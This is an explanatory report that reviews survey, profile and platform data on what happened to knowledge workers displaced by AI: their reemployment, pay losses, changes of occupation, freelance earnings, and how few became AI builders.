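The best evidence on job titles comes from Lightcast. Magrini's *Are workers changing their career strategy because of AI?* uses American profiles to find the next job of people who had worked in three occupations with high AI exposure, including SEO specialists, who help websites rank higher in search results. It compares 2019–2022 with 2023–2026.

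| Next job on the profile | Software engineers | SEO specialists | Translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same occupation, 2023–2026 | 50% | 15% | 22% |
| Management or advancement | 8%, then 6% | 17%, then 15% | Not reported |
| Founder | 2%, then 3% | Just over 2%, then just under 4% | Not reported |

The share who stayed in the same occupation was about the same as before ChatGPT, or slightly higher. Magrini concludes that workers are not abandoning these fields, at least not yet.

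That is reassuring about people who found another job, but it is weak evidence about how many needed one. If twice as many translators lost their work and the same share of those who found new jobs became translators again, the 22 percent would not change. Translators and SEO specialists who found new jobs mostly changed occupations in both periods, so leaving the field was normal for them long before AI could do much of their work.

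Magrini interprets the rise in founders as a sign that workers are taking charge of their careers while promotions become harder to get. This is possible, though "founder" can also describe someone who lost a job and is doing odd projects while looking for another. The rise among software engineers is only one percentage point.

Software engineers who did change occupation commonly moved into AI engineering and machine-learning engineering, neither of which had been a common destination before 2023. Moves into app and Java development became less common. Magrini does not give the share who went into AI. These people could already write software, so AI engineering was closely related to their previous work. Their moves are evidence that people who build other software can become AI builders, but not that workers without programming skills, such as translators, can.

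### Who moves into AI jobs

Revelio Labs' *AI Prompts a Rise in Career Changes* (2026) examines where people in AI jobs came from, rather than where displaced workers went. It covers AI engineers, who build the systems, and AI project coordinators, who manage their development and introduction. AI project coordinator grew fastest of all the roles people switch careers into.

People most often came from academia and research, followed by data analysis, with manufacturing engineering close behind. Fewer came from consulting and marketing. This pattern fits the German finding that people tend to move between jobs with similar tasks, since researchers and data analysts already do the kind of computational modelling and analysis that both AI jobs involve.

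Some of these workers probably moved because their own fields were shrinking. Job advertisements for the two AI roles rose by 33 percent over two years, while those for academic researchers fell by 8 percent, data analysts by 15 percent and research scientists by 25 percent. An accountant who hopes to become an engineer by working as a data analyst first would therefore find fewer openings, and would compete for them with people who already have the experience.

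About 18 percent of career changes into AI jobs happened within the same company, compared with 28 percent of all career changes. Revelio Labs attributes the gap to how technical AI work is. The usual route into AI engineering therefore seems to be a job at another company, even for workers who hope their current employer will move them into the role.

The figure may miss a paralegal who automates work in her office. If she keeps her title and her employer gives her more automations to build, her profile shows no career change.

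Revelio Labs also found that 38.5 percent of people who switched jobs moved to a different kind of role, up from 35 percent in 2019. It interprets the overall pattern as workers moving to where demand is strong rather than being pushed out of the labour force. Profiles are poor evidence that workers aren't being pushed out, since people who drop out of work often don't record it there.

### How many displaced workers found another job

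The government survey does count people without work. Between January 2023 and December 2025, about 3.3 million Americans lost a job they had held for at least three years, 746,000 more than in the previous survey period. In January 2026, 66.1 percent of them had a job, 18.3 percent were unemployed and 15.7 percent were neither working nor looking, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026).

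Displaced office workers found new work about as often as other displaced workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) reports that 65.3 percent of people displaced from management and professional jobs were working again, as were 69.2 percent of those from sales and office jobs. Two years earlier the figures were 63.1 and 67.0 percent. Each group has only a few hundred people in the sample, so changes this small could easily be due to chance. Unemployment among displaced professionals did rise, to 20.4 percent.

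Of the people who lost a full-time job and found another full-time job, 49 percent earned at least as much as before, down from 62 percent in the previous survey. These figures cover all occupations and exclude people who had found only part-time work or no work.

In the earlier survey, 74.5 percent of displaced workers aged 25 to 54 had a job again in January 2024, compared with 55.3 percent of those aged 55 to 64. The share was 57.9 percent among people whose employer had abolished their position and 70.3 percent among those whose workplace had closed or moved. A firm that replaces staff with AI usually stays open and abolishes positions, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to how workers displaced by AI would fare. Part of the gap may be due to selection, because a firm that stays open can choose whom to let go, and other employers may draw conclusions from that choice.

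Long job searches have become more common too. The Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026) reports that people who had been looking for work for six months or more made up a larger share of the unemployed in most age and education groups than before the pandemic. Graduates were still less likely to be among them, but their advantage was shrinking.

The government's figures show which occupations people lost but not what they do now. Some information on that comes from the outplacement firm LHH, which employers pay to help the people they lay off. *Career Reinvention Is a Defining Feature of Modern Employment* (Morgan, 2026) reports on more than 418,000 of its clients. In each of the past four years, between 56 and 58 percent moved into a different occupation. Of those who had worked in customer operations, fewer than 10 percent returned to it. The rest went into sales, supply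 chains, project management, marketing, consulting and similar work.

LHH sells help with career changes, and its clients' former employers paid for that help, so the clients are probably better placed than most displaced workers. Even so, the share changing occupation did not rise, as it should have if AI had recently started to force large numbers of people out of their occupations.

### What happens to pay

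Older data can show how long the damage lasts. Goldman Sachs economists Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels used surveys that followed more than 20,000 Americans, one group born in the 1950s and 1960s and another in the 1980s. They identified the occupations that lost the most jobs to technology in each decade since 1980 and examined what happened to people who lost work in them.

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects* that these workers took about a month longer to find a job than other displaced workers, and their pay fell by over 3 percent more. Over the following ten years, their real earnings grew by nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who had never lost a job, and by 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. For example, a worker whose real pay would have grown by 25 percent over the decade, from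 $80,000 to $100,000, would reach about $92,000 with 10 points less growth.

Mei and Rindels put much of the blame on the kind of job people took next. Displaced workers tended to move into more routine work that required less analysis and less dealing with people, because the technology that removed their old job had also made their knowledge less valuable. A recession added about three weeks to the extra time they spent unemployed. It also added 5 percentage points to their extra risk of losing work again, and the same to their extra risk of leaving the labour force.

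Younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much over the decade as others displaced by technology. They changed occupation more readily and moved into more analytical work. This does not necessarily conflict with the payroll data, in which young workers in exposed occupations have suffered most since 2022. Mei and Rindels studied people who had lost a job, while the recent fall in youth employment came mainly from firms hiring fewer beginners.

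People who took a vocational or technical course within three years of losing their job had about 2 percentage points more wage growth over the decade and were 10 points less likely to become unemployed again. They chose to enrol, so selection probably explains some of the difference. Even if the courses caused all of the extra wage growth, it would close only a fifth of the gap with people who never lost a job.

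More recent job changers have also accepted lower pay. Black Enterprise (2026) reports Revelio Labs data showing that 40 percent of white-collar workers who switched roles at the end of 2025 took a pay cut of more than 10 percent, the highest share in at least a decade. One of them, a technology worker named Scott, lost a senior manager's job in 2023, spent two years looking for a similar one and then took a six-month contract as a technician.

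### Why fewer workers are moving

*The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) used American data up to June 2026 and found no large increase in people in exposed occupations leaving their jobs and not finding others. Such an increase would be expected if AI had already made large numbers of knowledge workers unemployable. The paper instead found lower pay and less movement.

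Their study covers industries such as information, finance and professional services. It compares occupations with different AI exposure inside the same firm in the same year, before and after ChatGPT, so a bad year for the whole firm cannot explain the results. The researchers also account for how easily people can do each job from home. They report the difference between an occupation more exposed than 90 percent of jobs and one more exposed than only 10 percent.

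| Outcome | Change in the highly exposed occupation relative to the other |
|---|---|
| Typical hourly pay of all workers, 2025 | −4.9% |
| Pay in job advertisements, 2026 | −8.7% |
| Starting pay in new jobs, 2026 | −10.8% |
| Direct moves to another job, per year | −2.8 percentage points |
| Departures without a new job within 90 days | No detectable change |

Before ChatGPT, roughly 10 in 100 workers moved straight to another job each year. The 2.8-point drop would reduce that to about 7. More people in exposed jobs are therefore staying in them, probably because they have fewer good offers.

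The largest figure is the least certain, because Revelio Labs, which supplied the data, estimates most starting pay from the job title, employer, place and similar details. Advertised pay is a more direct measure, and it fell by nearly as much. All the figures are relative, so a fall of 10.8 percent could mean that pay in exposed jobs rose more slowly than elsewhere. The data on departures come from profiles, so people who were laid off and have not updated theirs may be missing.

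Starting pay fell by about 7.5 percent in junior positions, for workers over 40 as well as for young workers. A 45-year-old who changes careers and takes a junior position would therefore also be affected by the drop. Starting pay fell by about 3.2 percent in mid-level positions and showed no clear change in senior ones.

Fewer outside offers also weaken a worker's bargaining position with her current employer. Azar and colleagues found that, on average, 1 percent higher pay went with about 2.27 percent fewer departures. If *r* is the strength of that response, a standard model puts the gap between what a worker adds to revenue and what she earns at 1/(2*r*) of her pay. With an *r* of 2.27, the gap is 22 percent. If *r* fell to 1.8, the gap would widen to 28 percent, because the firm would lose fewer people by paying less. The researchers found that the response weakened after ChatGPT's release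 for highly exposed workers and hardly changed for the least exposed. They treat the formula as an illustration, since it ignores bargaining and much else, but a wider gap for highly exposed workers is plausible.

### Whether people escape from shrinking occupations

Song, Brand and colleagues argue in *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap* that workers in declining occupations tend to move into other declining ones. They used a national survey from 2018 to 2024 that asks people about their present job and their main job the year before. They kept only occupations with AI exposure above 50 percent and sorted these by whether the government expected them to grow, stay stable or decline over ten years. Statisticians, for example, are highly exposed but expected to grow in number, while word processors and typists are expected to decline.

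The paper's headline figure is that people who leave a declining occupation are 5.2 times more likely to enter another declining one than a growing one. Its data on the shares of movers suggest a much weaker pattern.

| Moved from | To a declining occupation | To a stable one | To a growing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining occupation | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Stable occupation | 23% | 47% | 29% |
| Growing occupation | 18% | 33% | 50% |

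By these shares, people leaving declining occupations were only about 1.4 times as likely to enter another declining one as a growing one. The 5.2 comes from a model that adjusts for the size of each occupation and for workers' characteristics. It is an odds ratio, and the paper's chart note implies that it compares these workers with people leaving stable occupations. It does not mean that five people move to another declining occupation for every one who moves out of declining work.

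The shares still support a weaker version of the claim. People from declining occupations were much more likely than others to end up in another declining one. Song and colleagues count a move as upward if typical pay in the new occupation is at least 5 percent higher. They estimate that 43 percent of moves from declining to growing occupations were upward, compared with 30 percent of moves between declining occupations. The estimates cover white workers aged 35 to 56 whose education ended with high school, so college graduates may do better.

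The survey includes people who moved by choice, and workers in declining occupations changed occupation at the same rate as those in stable ones (10.1 percent a year). Still, it seems fairly clear that a legal secretary is more likely to benefit from a move if the new occupation is growing, and a growing occupation can be one that AI is changing a great deal.

### What happened to freelancers

Freelancers feel a fall in demand sooner than employees, because clients can stop buying without laying anyone off. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* explains that researchers can see each freelancer's past jobs and earnings on Upwork, a marketplace where freelancers bid for short projects posted by clients. Researchers can therefore follow the same person before and after ChatGPT's release.

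According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence*, after ChatGPT's release, freelancers who did kinds of writing exposed to AI got 2 percent fewer jobs per month and earned 5 percent less, so the average job must have paid about 3 percent less. Translators also lost both work and income. These are short-run effects of early models, and models have improved greatly since.

Another study in the same review found that some writers and translators left the market, but demand for their work fell faster than their numbers, so those who stayed faced more competition. Flash developers had avoided this by switching to other kinds of programming, but translators have fewer related skills to sell.

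Averages understate the effect on people who lived on freelance income. Most freelancers in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) had earned nothing on the platform before ChatGPT, so they had no earnings to lose, and including them reduces the average effect.

Experience seems to have lost some of its value too. Upwork freelancers with stronger credentials and reputations used to have a clear advantage in getting hired, but that advantage had shrunk by 10.3 percent by early 2026, according to research by Siddiq and Zhang reported in UCLA Anderson Review. In the kinds of work most exposed to AI, cheaper freelancers won 7.9 percent more contracts. Clients may think that with AI one freelancer is nearly as good as another, although the data cannot show why they chose as they did. This is only weak evidence against the hope that experience will protect knowledge workers, since most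 of the advantage remained.

Freelancers who did AI work earned over 40 percent more per hour than those who did other work, according to Upwork in Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025). Upwork also says total earnings from AI jobs rose by 25 percent in a year. The 40 percent figure compares different kinds of work, so it has the same weakness as the largest premiums in job advertisements. Kelly Monahan, who runs Upwork's research institute, said the higher earnings typically went to people who already had experience in the field they were working in. That favours people who add AI to an established trade, such as designers or accountants.

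These studies don't show what became of freelancers who disappeared from the platform. Some may have found salaried jobs, and others may have stopped working.

### Hands-on work, old employers and leaving work

Teaching, health care and the skilled trades get a lot of attention as refuges from AI. *Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs* (Yoder, 2026) describes Keon Davis, who studied marketing and watched ChatGPT automate tasks from his summer internship. He joined Teach for America, which places graduates in schools, and now teaches eight- and nine-year-olds in New York.

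Enrolment at Teach for America rose by 43 percent between 2022 and 2025. Applications to Teachers of Tomorrow, another route into teaching, rose by 30 percent in 2026, and many newcomers told the programme they had feared for their previous jobs. The number of people aged 24 or under in registered apprenticeships rose by 20 percent between 2022 and 2024.

These figures are weak evidence of where displaced knowledge workers go. They include students, people who left a job before they could lose it, and people who would have become teachers or electricians anyway. Yoder notes that there is little research on how many people are retraining because of AI. People in public training programmes already often went into truck driving and health care, but few of them came from well-paid office work.

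Some workers go back to the employer that cut their jobs. Bussewitz (2026), in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts*, describes several such reversals. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, started recruiting human customer service staff again after its chief executive admitted that it had relied too much on a chatbot. Managers in finance, marketing, law and health care told the staffing firm Robert Half that they had cut jobs and then hired people to do much the same work, because the work needed human oversight or good relationships with clients.

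Ford is a less clear case. It hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after AI quality-control tools performed worse than expected, but those it promoted had never left, and it may have hired others from elsewhere.

Bussewitz says it is hard to know how common rehiring is, partly because companies do not like to publicise their mistakes. A firm can also refill a job without rehiring the person who used to do it. Brooks Holtom, a management professor at Georgetown University, suggests that workers who are offered a job back ask for a one-year contract with a payment if the job ends early. He also suggests they offer to check the AI's work, for example by auditing a chatbot's conversations with customers, which would give them a job that depends on a tool they did not build.

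Other displaced professionals take contract work training AI models, which can pay well but offers little security. Some stop working. The 15.7 percent of long-tenured displaced workers who had left the labour force by January 2026 include people who retired willingly, gave up looking for work, or are studying or caring for relatives. In January 2024, displaced workers aged 55 to 64 were more than three times as likely to be out of the labour force as those aged 25 to 54 (28.6 percent compared with 8.8 percent).

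### What became of the telephone operators

It is too early to know where people displaced by AI will be in ten years. The closest historical comparison that follows individuals is *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2020), which studies telephone operators. In the 1920s, this was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T and its local firms installed mechanical switches for more than half of the country's network, one city at a time, so that callers could dial for themselves.

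Cities switched at different times, so Feigenbaum and Gross could compare those that had switched with similar ones that had not, which makes the study unusually convincing. After a city switched, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent and never recovered. The job had employed about 2 percent of working women in that age group. Yet the next generation of young women was as likely to have a job as before. More of them became typists, secretaries and restaurant workers, at similar or slightly lower pay.

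The women who already worked as operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross traced them from one census to the next, ten years later. Many had married and changed their names, so the researchers used family trees that members of the public had built on a genealogy website. They then compared each operator with other working women of the same age, race, marital status and neighbourhood, and with operators in cities that still had switchboards.

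A decade later, operators whose exchange had become automatic were less likely to be working, and those who did work were more likely to be in a lower-paid occupation. Some had found other jobs in the telephone industry, while others, especially older operators, had left the workforce.

The comparison with today's accountants and paralegals is imperfect, partly because women at the time often stopped working when they married. AT&T's switches also replaced only one job in one industry and could not do the secretarial work that absorbed the next generation, whereas AI can do part of the work in many office jobs at once. The history still fits the Goldman Sachs results well: the labour market adjusted, mostly through people who had not yet chosen an occupation, while those who had invested in the old one bore the loss. Overall employment can therefore hold up even when a displaced worker of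 50 is worse off.

### How many became AI builders

No source gives the number of displaced knowledge workers who became AI builders. Lightcast and Revelio Labs can identify people who move into AI jobs, but not whether they had been laid off. The government survey identifies people who lost their jobs, but its published results do not include their new occupations. LHH has both pieces of information for its own clients, but its summary does not report AI jobs as a destination.

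Even if the Bureau of Labor Statistics published displaced workers' new occupations, the government survey would be unlikely to give a reliable figure for how many became AI builders. It covers about 60,000 of the country's roughly 130 million households, so each one represents about 2,200. If 1 percent of the 3.3 million long-tenured displaced workers, or 33,000 people, had become AI builders, the sample would include only about 15 of them. Chance alone could then move the estimate anywhere between about 0.6 and 1.4 percent.

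Probably only a small minority of displaced knowledge workers became AI builders, and most of them already worked with code or data. Software engineers could move into AI engineering without changing much of what they do, and most of the other recruits came from research and analysis. A displaced paralegal or office clerk who became an AI builder would be unusual, unless she automated the work she already knew and kept her old job title. These sources would not show such cases.
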